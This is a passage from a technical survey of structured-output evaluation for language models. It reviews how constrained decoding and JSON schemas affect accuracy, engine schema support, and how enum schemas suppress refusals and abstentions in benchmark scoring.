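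The proof also doesn't cover a schema that constrains the reasoning. Such a schema can remove both good and bad reasoning, and Nguyen and colleagues conclude that its effect on accuracy is indeterminate in general. The proof doesn't cover a change of prompt either, so it can't establish whether asking for JSON lowers accuracy in practice. It is best read as a result about strict scoring, where enforcing the schema is safe because the evaluator would reject everything outside it anyway.

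### Masking and the model's own distribution

An evaluator could also enforce a schema by drawing complete replies from the model, discarding any that break the schema and keeping the rest. This is rejection sampling, and it preserves the relative probabilities of the valid replies. If L is the set of valid replies, the probability of a valid reply x becomes

$$p(x \mid \text{valid}) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{x' \in L} p(x')}$$

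Masking can give a different result because it checks only whether the text so far could still become valid, not how likely the model was to complete it validly.

A small change to the café example shows how masking differs from rejection sampling. Suppose that most replies starting with "A" are sentences such as "A glance at the bars shows...". Of the 0.25 probability for "A", 0.20 leads to such sentences and only 0.05 to the bare letter. Rejection sampling discards the sentences, which leaves 0.05 for A and 0.15 for B, so B's probability is 75%. Masking keeps the full 0.25 for A, so B's probability is 37.5%. It then forces every reply that began with "A" to end there, which counts the article "A" as the answer coffee.

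With the original numbers, where any reply that began with an answer letter ended there, both methods give 37.5%. Sampling from the true distribution would not have restored the 69%, because the sentences that concluded B break the schema under either method. Better sampling corrects the errors caused by a mask that ignores what comes after the next token, but it doesn't help when the schema excludes the model's usual way of answering.

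*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five-digit strings of zeros and ones. The grammar accepts 00000 and all 16 strings that start with 1, and the model assigns every string the same probability. Each of the 17 valid strings should therefore have a probability of 1/17. With masking, the first digit is 0 half the time and only zeros can follow it, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

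*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) describes how masking divides the probability of each valid reply by the product of the Z values along its path, where Z is the total probability the model gave to the allowed tokens at each position. This boosts some replies more than others, and the boost is larger when a reply passes through positions where the model strongly preferred disallowed tokens. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) explains that an exact method would weight each allowed token by the model's chance of completing a valid reply after it.

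Lee and colleagues note that exact sampling from this distribution is intractable, so researchers approximate it:

- Dang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals*, use sequential Monte Carlo, which extends many partial replies in parallel and reweights them as it goes. Their method approached the target distribution with far fewer parallel replies than the same procedure based on ordinary masking.
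- Özgü and colleagues train a small model on 1,000 unconstrained replies per grammar to estimate the chance that a partial reply will end up valid. The versions that used all the available information brought the output roughly four to five times closer to the true distribution than masking did, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, and took at most 1.25 times as long.

Özgü and colleagues tested their method on text-only tasks with formal grammars, such as database queries. They measured closeness to the model's own distribution rather than accuracy. For a single option letter inside a JSON field, the correction would probably be small when the model would have written a bare letter there anyway.

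### Which schemas an engine accepts

These restrictions hold only if the engine enforces the schema as written. Geng and colleagues tested six engines on thousands of real schemas. For each engine, the table shows the share of schemas it accepted without an error, then the share for which the output also fitted the schema.

| Engine | Function signatures | GitHub schemas, 10–30 fields | GitHub schemas, 100–500 fields |
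|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 98% / 96% | 90% / 86% | 60% / 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% / 95% | 85% / 75% | 61% / 39% |
| XGrammar | 100% / 93% | 91% / 79% | 69% / 28% |
| Outlines | 99% / 95% | 86% / 59% | 47% / 3% |
| OpenAI | 89% / 89% | 30% / 29% | 9% / 9% |
| Gemini | 86% / 86% | 8% / 7% | under 1% |

The four open-source engines ran with a small Llama model, while OpenAI and Google used their own models, so the second figures aren't directly comparable between the two groups. The open-source versions also date from late 2024, and the commercial services have changed since then. Even so, the commercial services rejected most complex schemas but nearly always complied with those they accepted, whereas the open-source engines accepted many schemas that they then failed to satisfy. Outlines failed mostly because it timed out.

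An engine can also, without reporting an error, allow output that the schema forbids (under-constraining) or block output that the schema permits (over-constraining). In a separate test with 43 categories of schema features, XGrammar failed to process schemas in 3 categories but allowed invalid output in 38. Guidance failed to process schemas in 25 categories and allowed invalid output in 1. Over-constraining is more serious for accuracy because it can block the right answer and so break the first condition of the theorem.

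A plain multiple-choice schema should cause few problems, since all six engines supported enums. Number ranges, such as a rating from 0 to 7, are less reliable. OpenAI lists the `minimum` and `maximum` keywords as supported, and Google has added them for Gemini, but Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* states that numerical constraints aren't supported for Claude. Anthropic's Python library transforms a schema before sending it, so the rules applied during decoding may differ from the ones the evaluator wrote.

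OpenAI also makes every field mandatory. A field can be left empty only if the schema lists null as an allowed value, so an evaluator adapting a schema with optional fields has to decide whether the model may leave an answer blank. OpenAI's other limits, such as 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting and 1,000 enum values, are unlikely to affect an ordinary benchmark.

*ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a rejected schema can matter in a multimodal test. It gave six commercial models 35 PDF documents and asked for JSON that fitted one of five schemas. With the schema in the prompt, 107 of 210 attempts (51%) produced valid output. With each provider's structured output mode, which is meant to guarantee valid output, only 77 (37%) did.

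Of the net loss of 30 valid outputs, 26 came from the 31-field résumé schema. All three providers rejected that schema, so its valid outputs fell from 26 of 42 attempts to none. On the other four schemas combined, valid outputs fell only slightly, from 81 to 77 of 168 attempts.

Providers keep expanding the range of schemas they accept. A February 2026 update to Anthropic's *Structured outputs on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) announces support for more complex schemas, so fewer providers might reject the résumé schema today. At the time of the test, a benchmark that counted rejected requests as wrong answers would have given all six models zero on the résumés, even though the providers' software rejected the requests before any model had read a page.

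## Does requiring JSON lower measured accuracy?

Requiring JSON may make a model's answers worse than its free-text answers, even when every reply fits the schema. Published results range from a loss of more than 40 percentage points to a gain of more than 80, and much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers compared and how they scored it. A full test has three conditions: free text, a format request, and the same request with constrained decoding. Comparing the first two shows the effect of requesting the format, and comparing the last two shows the effect of enforcing it. Nearly all the evidence comes from text-only evaluations.

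### The 2024 experiment and the objection to it

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, gave five models three reasoning tasks and four classification tasks. The models answered in free text, in a format specified in the prompt, or in JSON mode. On the reasoning tasks, JSON mode usually gave the lowest scores and free text the highest. On the classification tasks, JSON mode was competitive and sometimes best. Gemini 1.5 Flash was much better at choosing among 49 possible diagnoses when it answered in JSON mode.

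Tam and colleagues suggest that JSON mode helped with classification by limiting the possible answers. That seems doubtful, because JSON mode doesn't limit what the fields contain. Their other suggestion, that free-text replies caused more extraction errors, is more plausible.

The reasoning losses are hard to interpret because the conditions differed in more than format. In a task that required joining the last letters of several words, GPT-3.5 Turbo in JSON mode put the "answer" field before the "reason" field in every reply, so it answered before writing any reasoning.

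The wording of the request also affected accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 76.0% in free text, 74.7% when the prompt asked for JSON, and 49.3% when the prompt also specified a schema. Claude 3 Haiku scored 86.5%, 87.0% and 23.4% under the same three conditions. Tam and colleagues conclude that parsing errors were not the main cause of such losses. This is convincing for GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose JSON replies almost always parsed. But Tam and colleagues also report that 60% of Claude 3 Haiku's JSON replies on GSM8K failed to parse, which could account for most of its loss.

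According to Nguyen and colleagues, the software company dottxt objected in 2024 that the constrained and unconstrained conditions were not fairly matched. A test in the original paper, by Tam and colleagues, supports the objection. GPT-4o-mini scored higher on all three reasoning tasks with OpenAI's newly introduced enforced schemas than with a format request alone. On GSM8K, it scored 91.7% with enforcement, 87.2% with the request and 94.6% in free text.

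### Separating the request from enforcement

Lee and colleagues designed an experiment to measure the two negative effects separately. They tested six open-weight models with 3 to 32 billion parameters and four commercial models on competition maths (MATH-500), graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) and logic puzzles (ZebraLogic). Each model answered in free text and in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. The researchers counted a right answer even if the reply broke the format.

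The table shows the averages for the open-weight models when they had no separate reasoning phase.

| Condition | Replies in a valid format | Accuracy, all four formats | Accuracy, JSON only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free text | – | 61.5% | 61.5% |
| Format request | 55.7% | 57.3% | 56.4% |
| Request with constrained decoding | 92.2% | 55.7% | 54.3% |

These figures combine three versions of the prompt. With the fullest version, which included both the grammar and worked examples, the request lowered accuracy by 3.9 points and enforcement lowered it by another 1.6. The researchers ran McNemar tests on 72 combinations of model, task and format. Of the 39 combinations with a significant effect, 36 showed it with the request alone.

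Enforcing JSON reduces accuracy only slightly on average, but some of the losses are large. For Qwen3-8B on MATH-500, asking for JSON lowered accuracy by 9.1 points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by another 6.5. For SmolLM3-3B, the drops were 11.9 and 10.9 points.

Requesting JSON lowered accuracy by about the same amount on average on the multiple-choice questions in GPQA (6.9 points) as on MATH-500 (6.6 points). Only 7 of 48 comparisons on GPQA were significant, compared with 41 of 48 on MATH-500. GPQA has only 198 questions, so a loss of that size often fails to reach significance.

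Scoring with fixed rules also inflated the measured loss. Lee and colleagues found an average loss of 10.1 points on MATH-500 with fixed rules but 6.6 points with an LLM judge, so about a third of the original loss came from right answers that the rules missed. Switching to the judge matters much more for Markdown than for JSON. Across all ten models, without enforcement, the judge accepted answers that the rules had rejected in 10.5% of Markdown replies, 4.4% of JSON replies and 3.3% of free-text replies.

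### Models that lose nothing, and models that reason first

Three of the four commercial models scored slightly higher when the prompt requested an output format than when they answered in free text. On average across tasks and formats, Claude Haiku 4.5 gained 1.2 points, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano each gained 2.5, and the older GPT-5-nano lost 5.2.

GPT-5.4-nano handled enforced JSON well, but enforced XML lowered its MATH-500 score by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with placeholders about how to proceed instead of doing the calculation. Lee and colleagues think its training on structured output had concentrated on JSON.

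Among the open-weight models, 71% of structured replies were shorter than the same model's free-text reply to the same question. Right answers became wrong most often when the length changed most, in either direction. This suggests that the format changes how much working a model writes down, and it fits the results of two remedies:

- In the two-call method, the model answers in free text and a second call puts the answer into the required format. This raised accuracy by an average of 6.8 points over a single call. It significantly improved 42 of the 72 combinations and worsened 2.
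- With thinking enabled, the model reasons in a hidden trace before it writes the formatted reply. This raised accuracy by an average of 9.2 points, but it significantly worsened 11 combinations.

The two-call result may overstate how much accuracy reformatting alone can recover. The second call also included the original question, so the model could correct the first answer. Some models scored well above their free-text results. OLMo 3.1 32B, for example, gained 8 points on GPQA.

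### A result that blames enforcement

Verma ran the same three conditions on 200 GSM8K problems with five random seeds and came to the opposite conclusion.

| Model | Free text | JSON requested | JSON enforced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 90.9% | 95.1% | 93.9% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 73.8% | 79.5% | 75.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.9% | 80.5% | 55.2% |

Asking for JSON raised accuracy for two models and lowered it by 3.4 points for the third. Enforcing JSON lowered accuracy by 1.2, 4.4 and 25.3 points, and Verma concludes that the decoder causes the loss. That conclusion depends heavily on Llama-3.1-8B, because the loss for Qwen3-8B was small and Verma describes the gpt-oss result under enforcement as noisy.

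The chapter doesn't state whether the grammar had a field for reasoning. Qwen3-8B could hardly have solved 93.9% of the problems without writing out any steps, so the grammar probably allowed them. Llama-3.1-8B may have written fewer steps. Comparing the lengths of its replies with and without enforcement would help test this.

In another of Verma's experiments, Llama-3.1-8B had to choose a function and fill in its arguments. The model's accuracy was 55.5% with and without an enforced schema. It wrote valid calls every time even without enforcement, so the mask had little to block. The model's 25-point loss on maths under enforced JSON therefore does not extend to every task.

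Verma's first comparison produced a spurious format effect of 27 points because thinking mode was still on. In free text, the token limit cut off Qwen3-8B's long reasoning before the answer, so the model scored only 27.2%, although it normally solves about 92% of these problems. The effect disappeared when Verma turned thinking off.

### Matched prompts

Nguyen and colleagues kept the prompt and the expected format the same and changed only whether software enforced the format. On GSM8K and two letter-joining tasks, enforcement never lowered a model's average score. Some gains in JSON were large, with Gemma2-9B rising from 0% to 86.7% on GSM8K.

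Gemma's original score was zero because only 0.2% of its replies parsed. The strict scoring rejects JSON in a code fence and also a correct object that follows a free-text explanation. The next table shows how much this affects accuracy. Its last two columns give answered-only accuracy, the number of correct answers divided by the number of replies with an extracted answer. These values are approximate because they are calculated from the reported accuracies and parse rates.

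| Model, GSM8K in JSON | Parse rate, request only | Accuracy, request only | Accuracy, enforced | Answered-only, request only | Answered-only, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 28.5% | 17.6% | 63.4% | 62% | 65% |
| Llama3-8B | 58.7% | 42.1% | 71.8% | 72% | 72% |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.6% | 56.7% | 90.9% | 91% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 82.2% | 61.0% | 69.9% | 74% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B | 96.7% | 85.3% | 88.3% | 88% | 88% |

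For three of the five models, enforcement raised accuracy because more replies could be parsed. It made almost no difference to how often an extracted answer was right. An extractor that accepted code fences might have recovered part of the gain without enforcement.

Writing the reasoning inside the JSON object still lowered accuracy. With enforcement in both cases, Llama3-8B scored 71.8% on GSM8K when it reasoned in a JSON field and 77.8% when it reasoned freely and then wrote a short object. The corresponding scores for Qwen3-1.7B were 63.4% and 75.8%. On the four-word letter-joining task, Llama3-8B scored 2.0% when it reasoned in a JSON field and 71.0% when it reasoned freely first.

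Nguyen and colleagues attribute this gap to the prompt and format rather than to the mask, but their data can't fully establish that for Llama3-8B. Without enforcement, the model's JSON score on this task was zero, and on a longer version of the task none of its JSON replies parsed. A more lenient extractor might have found many correct answers in those replies, and enforcement would then have looked harmful.

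Limiting the permitted values helped more consistently than enforcing the format. On the four-word task, Llama3-8B scored 53.6% when it reasoned freely and then wrote any string in the answer field, and 71.0% when the schema accepted only four letters. Some of this gain came from answers such as "H E N E", which a normalisation rule could have repaired by removing the spaces. In other cases, the restriction restored a letter that the model had found in its reasoning but left out of its answer.

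A list of permitted values can also lower accuracy if it doesn't match the prompt. In a small test with film reviews, the prompt asked four models for "Positive" or "Negative". Restricting the output to those two words changed accuracy by at most 0.2 points, but allowing only substitutes such as "Good" and "Disappointing" lowered it by 5.6 to 9.2 points.

### One set of replies, two verdicts

Different scoring rules explain much of the disagreement between studies. Verma asked Qwen3-8B to answer GSM8K problems in JSON, without enforcing the format, and reported 95.1% accuracy. Nguyen and colleagues did the same and reported 56.7%. Enforcing JSON lowered Verma's score slightly and raised Nguyen and colleagues' score by 34 points, to about the same level.

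The same change of rule could reverse Lee and colleagues' result. They accepted right answers in any format and found that enforcement lowered accuracy by 1.6 points. If they had marked invalid replies wrong, and valid and invalid replies had contained right answers equally often, accuracy would have been about 32% with the request (0.557 × 57.3%) and 51% with enforcement (0.922 × 55.7%), a gain of 19 points.

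*The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) reports both kinds of score for three small models with 0.5 to 1.7 billion parameters. The models answered synthetic text problems, first with a request for JSON and then with an enforced schema containing only an answer field.

| Task | Right answer in any format: requested → enforced | Right answer in valid JSON: requested → enforced |
|---|---|---|
| Two-step arithmetic | 32.2% → 5.3% | 3.3% → 5.3% |
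| Tracking objects | 29.0% → 16.5% | 29.0% → 16.5% |
| True/false logic | 36.8% → 33.3% | 27.2% → 33.3% |
| All five tasks | 19.7% → 11.0% | 12.0% → 11.0% |

On arithmetic, enforcement either removed most of the right answers or slightly improved the score, depending on the column.

The effect also varied by model. Enforcement raised SmolLM2-1.7B's accuracy even when scoring accepted answers in any format, but lowered the accuracy of both Qwen2.5 models. Qwen2.5-3B fell from 39.0% to 23.7%.

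In one of Ray's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B turned 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. It got 91.5% of the entries right when asked for JSON, but only 48.0% with an enforced schema. Every reply was valid in both conditions, so parsing can't account for the difference. Nearly all the failures involved a wrong duration, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting.

A mask shouldn't change greedy replies that already fit the schema, so the engine may have blocked variations that the validator accepted, such as a different field order or spacing. Otherwise, the prompts or decoding settings must have differed. The 43.5-point loss comes from one combination of model, schema and software, so it would be risky to generalise from it.

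### Schema size and token limits

The answer-only schema in Ray's main experiment left no room to work through the problem. In a smaller study of four models, accuracy was 31.5% with a request for JSON and 26.8% with an enforced answer-only schema. It rose to 36.5% when the schema included a rationale field, and to 40.7% when the model solved the problem first and the answer was formatted afterwards.

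*Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) varied the size of the schema on 100 of the hardest problems in the MATH collection. It requested the format but did not enforce it. The largest schema asked for the known values, an approach, a series of verified steps and other details.

| Model | Free text | Answer only | One reasoning field | Largest schema |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 86.0% | 89.7% | 90.3% | 55.3% |
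| GPT-4o | 56.3% | 17.0% | 58.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 59.0% | 53.7% | 58.3% | 36.3% |

With a simple schema that had one reasoning field, GPT-4o-mini scored less than a point lower than in free text, and the other two models scored slightly higher. A typical benchmark needs little more than such a schema, so the large losses in the last column may be mostly irrelevant to it.

The detailed instructions explain only part of the accuracy loss from the largest schema. In Fan's main comparison, Haiku scored 88.7% with a short free-text prompt, 80.7% with a prose prompt that asked for the same details as the schema, and 52.5% with the schema. GPT-4o-mini scored 62.3%, 53.7% and 34.3% in the same three conditions.

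Truncation caused much of Haiku's remaining loss. Under the original limit of 2,048 tokens, 49% of its JSON replies were cut off. Raising the limit to 8,192 tokens increased its score from 52.5% to 84.0%, 4.7 points below its free-text score. GPT-4o-mini's replies had not reached the original limit, and raising it barely helped.

Fan reports no extraction failures and concludes that the losses reflect reasoning errors. But when the extractor couldn't parse the JSON, it took the last number in the reply, so it could return a number even from a truncated solution. Of the 49 truncated replies, 45 were marked incorrect.

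Token limits and schema size probably also explain why Haiku lost 36.2 points here but none in the experiment by Lee and colleagues. That experiment allowed 8,192 tokens and used a simple JSON object with reasoning and an answer.

Fan argues that requiring a format lowers accuracy when a model has little spare capacity for the task. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 0.6 points with the largest schema, which fits this account. However, in a later check of the same condition, it scored 60% and 63%, down from 93% in the original batch. Fan attributes the drop to changes in the commercial service, but whatever its cause, it weakens the claim that strong models are unaffected. Claude Opus 4.7 also fell from 96.2% to 91.0% on 133 competition problems, but that difference wasn't statistically significant.

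Fan reports that a 2026 study by Yuan and colleagues used causal inference and found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios. This doesn't rule out large losses in accuracy in particular cases. Asking for JSON changed accuracy by no more than 4 points on GSM8K, which was easy for all four of Fan's main models.

### Evidence from images and audio

Evidence for multimodal models is limited. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) measures how accurately models extract information into JSON from text, images and audio. However, the models received the images as text transcribed by software and the audio as written meeting transcripts, so the benchmark doesn't test vision or hearing.

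One of its experiments isolates enforcement. Three models filled in schemas for 115 meeting transcripts, and the prompt contained the schema in both conditions.

| Model | Correct values, request only | Correct values, enforced | Valid replies, request only | Valid replies, enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 23.7% | 27.0% | 86.0% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 19.0% | 21.2% | 77.3% | 86.9% |
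| GPT-5.4 | 18.0% | 17.3% | 86.9% | 80.8% |

The share of correct values changed by −0.7 to +3.3 points. An invalid reply scores zero for its values, so these changes mostly follow the share of valid replies. Dividing the share of correct values by the share of valid replies gives a figure that changed by less than a point for every model. As with the JSON results on GSM8K, enforcement mainly affected how many replies could be scored. The experiment had no free-text condition, so it can't show how asking for JSON itself affected accuracy.

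*SO-Bench* (Feng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) pairs about 1,800 real images (screenshots, photographs, documents and charts) with JSON schemas. Claude 4.5 Sonnet produced valid objects for 96.5% of them and filled in 62.3% of the fields correctly, but only 5.2% of its objects were right in every field.

Models can rank differently on valid output and on field accuracy. Qwen3-VL-32B produced valid objects only 47.7% of the time, compared with 87.2% for Qwen2.5-VL-32B, but it filled in slightly more of the fields correctly (58.4% compared with 57.3%). If invalid objects had scored zero, Qwen3-VL-32B could not have exceeded 47.7% and would probably have fallen well behind. Every model received a schema, so the scores don't show how well the models would have read the images if they had answered in free text.

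The earlier experiment on emotions in faces comes closer to such a comparison, but it replaced one JSON list with 40 separate questions, so it doesn't isolate the effect of JSON.

The text results suggest that requiring JSON should lower a VLM's accuracy only slightly when it just has to read a label or choose an option, and more when it has to combine several values from a chart. This is a prediction, and evaluators shouldn't use the 3.9-point average from text-only models to correct a VLM's score.

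## What happens to refusals when the output must fit a schema?

A refusal is usually a sentence, and a strict schema may have no field where a sentence can go. Constrained decoding can therefore remove refusals that the model would have given in free text from the results. Commercial providers handle some refusals outside the schema, so an evaluation script may miss them.

### How an enum removes a refusal

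Suppose an evaluator shows a model a blurred photograph of a menu and asks which of four dishes costs the most. In free text, the model starts a refusal such as "I can't read the prices" with probability 0.60 and otherwise gives a letter. An enum that accepts only A to D blocks the refusal, and the software divides each letter's probability by their total, 0.40, as the section on schemas explained.

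| Reply | Free text | Enum with A to D |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 0.60 | 0 |
| A | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| B | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| C | 0.05 | 0.125 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.125 |

If A is correct, strict accuracy (correct answers divided by all items) rises from 20% to 50%, although the model has no more information about the menu. Answered-only accuracy was already 50% in free text, because half of the model's letters were A. The share of wrong answers also rises from 20% to 50%, but a benchmark that publishes only accuracy doesn't show this.

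With greedy decoding, the model would refuse every time in free text and answer A every time under the enum, so its score on this item would go from 0 to 1. If the prices are illegible, refusing is the right response, and the enum forces the model to guess instead.

If a schema accepts only a letter as the answer, the model must choose one even if the schema has a "reasoning" field before it. The model can write in that field that the prices in an image are too blurred to read, but a script that reads only the "answer" field will record the letter as an ordinary answer.

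### Four schema designs

An evaluator can give the model a way to decline within the schema. The four designs below differ in what the evaluator can learn about refusals.

| Design | Values the schema accepts | What the evaluator learns |
|---|---|---|
| No way to decline | A, B, C or D | Which letter the model gives when it has to choose |
| Extra option | A, B, C, D or "cannot determine" | That the model reported too little information |
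| Nullable answer | A, B, C, D or null | That there is no answer, but not why |
| Separate status field | A letter or null, plus a status such as "answered", "cannot determine" or "declined" | Whether the model answered and, broadly, why not |

The first design is reasonable for testing forced choices, but it guarantees a refusal rate of zero, so that rate is not evidence that a model would answer if it could refuse.

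An extra option such as "cannot determine" records abstentions but can misclassify other refusals. A model that refuses to identify a person in a photograph might choose it because no other option fits, and the evaluator would then count the refusal as a lack of information.

The wording of the option can also cause a scoring error. Anthropic doesn't guarantee that enum values will keep their capitalisation, and warns that changes typically affect the first letter of a word after a space. The option "cannot determine" could therefore come back as "cannot Determine", which an exact comparison would not match. A case-insensitive comparison prevents this.

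If the schema allows a null answer, the evaluator can't tell whether a model that returns null couldn't read the menu, objected to the question or overlooked the field. An empty string or list is just as ambiguous, and the section on missing answers discusses the empty answer arrays in JMed48k. Google's interface also lets the model leave out an optional field. The sample reply in Google's guide omits a recipe's preparation time, which the source text didn't give.

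Nullable fields need testing before use. A sample schema in OpenAI's guide sets the type of a temperature unit to string or null but lists only "F" and "C" in the enum. Under standard JSON Schema rules, a value must match both the type and the enum, so null would be invalid. Listing null in the enum as well is safer. Anthropic allows at most 16 fields with alternative types, such as string or null, in one request. A schema with a nullable rating for each of the 40 emotions in EmoNet-Face-HQ would exceed that limit.

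A status field gives the most information, but it can contradict the answer, as when the status is "cannot determine" and the answer is B. The `anyOf` keyword can prevent this by offering the model two kinds of object. Google's guide uses it for spam detection, where the fields depend on the verdict. For the menu, the two kinds of reply could look like this:

```text
{"result": {"status": "answered", "answer": "B"}}
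{"result": {"status": "cannot determine", "reason": "The prices are too blurred."}}
```

The outer "result" field is there because OpenAI doesn't accept `anyOf` at the top level of a schema. As with reasoning, the status should come before the answer so that it can affect the model's choice.

An evaluator could also require an answer letter in every reply and ask separately whether the model would have declined if allowed. This gives a forced-choice score and an abstention rate from the same run. However, a model may report uncertainty differently when it must answer than when it can decline.

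### Why an extra option doesn't restore the refusals

Adding "cannot determine" to the schema does not transfer the 0.60 probability of a refusal to that option. Constrained decoding compares tokens without considering their meaning, so it blocks "I can't read the prices" even though the new option means much the same thing.

Suppose that, of the 0.60, sentences beginning with "I" hold 0.58 and the exact text "cannot determine" holds 0.02. The allowed replies now have a total probability of 0.42, so the new option gets

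$$\frac{0.02}{0.42} \approx 0.048$$

The model declines 4.8% of the time instead of 60%. The four letters share the other 95.2%, and A alone gets 47.6%. With greedy decoding, the model would still answer A every time. To keep the refusal rate at 60%, the new option would need the full 0.60 probability before masking.

Mentioning the refusal option in the prompt should help, because the model may then use that wording instead of its own. But it can also lead the model to choose the option on questions it would otherwise have answered. The resulting rate shows how often the model chooses that option under that prompt. To measure its refusal rate in free text, the evaluator has to run the model without the schema.

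### Tool choice with "None" always available

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, tested whether small models still decline when both the prompt and the schema allow it. In the text-only task, taken from the MetaTool benchmark, a model reads a user's request and a list of ten software tools, then must name the right tool or answer "None" if none is suitable. Lee used 200 requests, each presented once with a list that contained a suitable tool and once with a list that didn't.

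Three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, received the requests in English and Korean. Lee kept the prompt identical and changed only how generation worked:

- In the free condition, the model could write up to 256 tokens.
- In the stopped condition, generation ended at the first line break.
- In the enum condition, generation also ended there, and the model could write only one of the ten tool names or "None".

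The stopped condition is useful because an enum both limits the words the model can use and ends the reply early. The table shows abstention accuracy, the share of requests without a suitable tool that the model correctly declined. The last column shows the change in accuracy on requests that had a suitable tool.

| Model and language | Free | Stopped | Enum | Change from free to enum, in points | Same change when a tool was suitable |
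|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, English | 65.0% | 59.0% | 35.5% | −29.5 | +17.0 |
| 0.6B, Korean | 64.0% | 44.0% | 63.5% | −0.5 | +20.0 |
| 1.7B, English | 77.0% | 74.5% | 50.5% | −26.5 | +11.2 |
| 1.7B, Korean | 73.0% | 61.5% | 48.5% | −24.5 | +10.1 |
| 4B, English | 57.0% | 57.0% | 48.2% | −8.8 | +59.6 |
| 4B, Korean | 58.2% | 57.7% | 59.7% | +1.5 | +62.7 |

Abstention accuracy fell significantly in four of the six cells and did not rise significantly in any. These drops are much larger than the 1.6-point average loss from enforcement in *The Format Tax*, which used tasks where the model always had an answer to give. *The Format Tax* warned against applying its results to tool calls.

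A single accuracy figure could easily hide the losses. Averaged over the six cells, abstention accuracy fell by 14.7 points and tool selection accuracy rose by 30.1, so accuracy on the evenly mixed set rose by 7.7. The enum looks better as the share of requests without a suitable tool shrinks. If such requests made up a tenth of the test, the 0.6B model's overall accuracy in English would rise by about 12 points, even though its accuracy on those requests fell by 29.5.

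The large gains for the 4B model came mostly from ending the reply early. In the free condition, the model often named several tools, and Lee's scoring rule counted those replies as wrong. Ending the reply after the first line raised its tool selection score by about 50 points before the enum had any effect.

### What the enum repaired

In Korean, the 0.6B model's abstention accuracy barely changed between the free and enum conditions, but the stopped condition shows two large effects that nearly cancelled out. Ending the reply at the first line lowered accuracy by 20.0 points, and adding the enum raised it by 19.5. Comparing only the free and enum conditions would have suggested that the constraint had no effect.

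Lee examined the 698 abstentions that were wrong in the stopped condition and right with the enum. The stopped reply contained no readable answer in 545 of them and a readable but wrong answer in the other 153. There were no cases among the 698 where the model made the right decision and lost the point only because of the scoring rule. Lee concludes that the enum makes output readable but doesn't improve the model's judgement.

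The accuracy figures also imply that the enum turned 1,176 correct abstentions into wrong answers, so it made more answers wrong than it fixed. Both counts cover five runs of each request, and those runs often gave the same reply. Lee used greedy decoding, so the mask doesn't change a reply made up entirely of allowed tokens. Most of the lost abstentions therefore probably began with other words or contained "None" in a form that the grammar blocked. The menu example has the same problem, because an available option doesn't help a model that declines in different words.

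Lee also measured how much of the first token's probability the enum would block. For the two larger models, correct abstentions were more likely to disappear when that share was higher. The smallest model showed no clear relationship. In an exploratory analysis, blocking had little effect on an item until the blocked share reached about 0.48, then the effect rose steeply. This threshold comes from one task and shouldn't serve as a general safety limit.

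Some evidence counts against Lee's account of the repairs. Across 16 models, the enum helped more when the model had made more errors in the stopped condition, regardless of whether those errors were unreadable replies or readable wrong answers. The count of individual repairs is more direct evidence, but it doesn't rule out the simpler explanation that weak results have more room to improve.

The prompt format also limits how far the results apply. Lee had the models continue a plain text instead of using the chat format they were trained on. Without the enum, between 9.2% and 65.2% of the plain-text replies were unreadable, depending on the model and language, compared with at most 1.8% in the chat format. A chat evaluation would therefore have far fewer unreadable replies for the enum to fix. The enum might also prevent more abstentions in the chat format, because it would block a larger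 share of the first token's probability, but Lee didn't test it there.

### The same benchmark with other models

An earlier experiment on MetaTool had more mixed results. In *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2025) tested four models on requests with no suitable tool, which the benchmark uses to measure "reliability". Their JSON schema accepted the tool names and "None". They also tested this schema with each tool renamed to something the model tended to call it.

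| Model | Reliability, free text | Reliability, enum | Reliability, enum with new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 83.6% | 60.9% | 74.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 78.3% | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B | 43.6% | 72.3% | 65.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 53.5% | 66.2% | 66.3% |

Lee, Song and colleagues suggest that the enum biased Qwen2.5-3B towards naming a tool. Their experiment didn't test this, and it can't explain the results for the two Llama models, which declined correctly far more often with the enum. Those models were the least reliable in free text, so they had the most room to improve.

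Giving the tools more familiar names recovered 13.6 of the 22.7 points that Qwen2.5-3B had lost, although "None" was an option throughout. How often a model declines can therefore depend on the wording of the other options. The same change lowered Llama3.2-3B's reliability by 6.8 points, so familiar names don't help every model.

Neither experiment used images. A VLM that has to choose between "cannot determine" and four letters is similarly restricted, but the size and even the direction of the effect could differ between models. An evaluator would have to measure it with questions that can't be answered from the image.

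### Refusals outside the schema

Commercial interfaces can also report a refusal outside the schema, either in a separate part of the response or through a status code that indicates why the usual output is missing.

| Provider | How the interface reports a refusal or block | What happens to the JSON |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A separate `refusal` field, or a content item of type "refusal" in the newer Responses interface | The refusal need not fit the schema |
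| Anthropic | `stop_reason` is "refusal", with a policy category in `stop_details` | The output may not match the schema |
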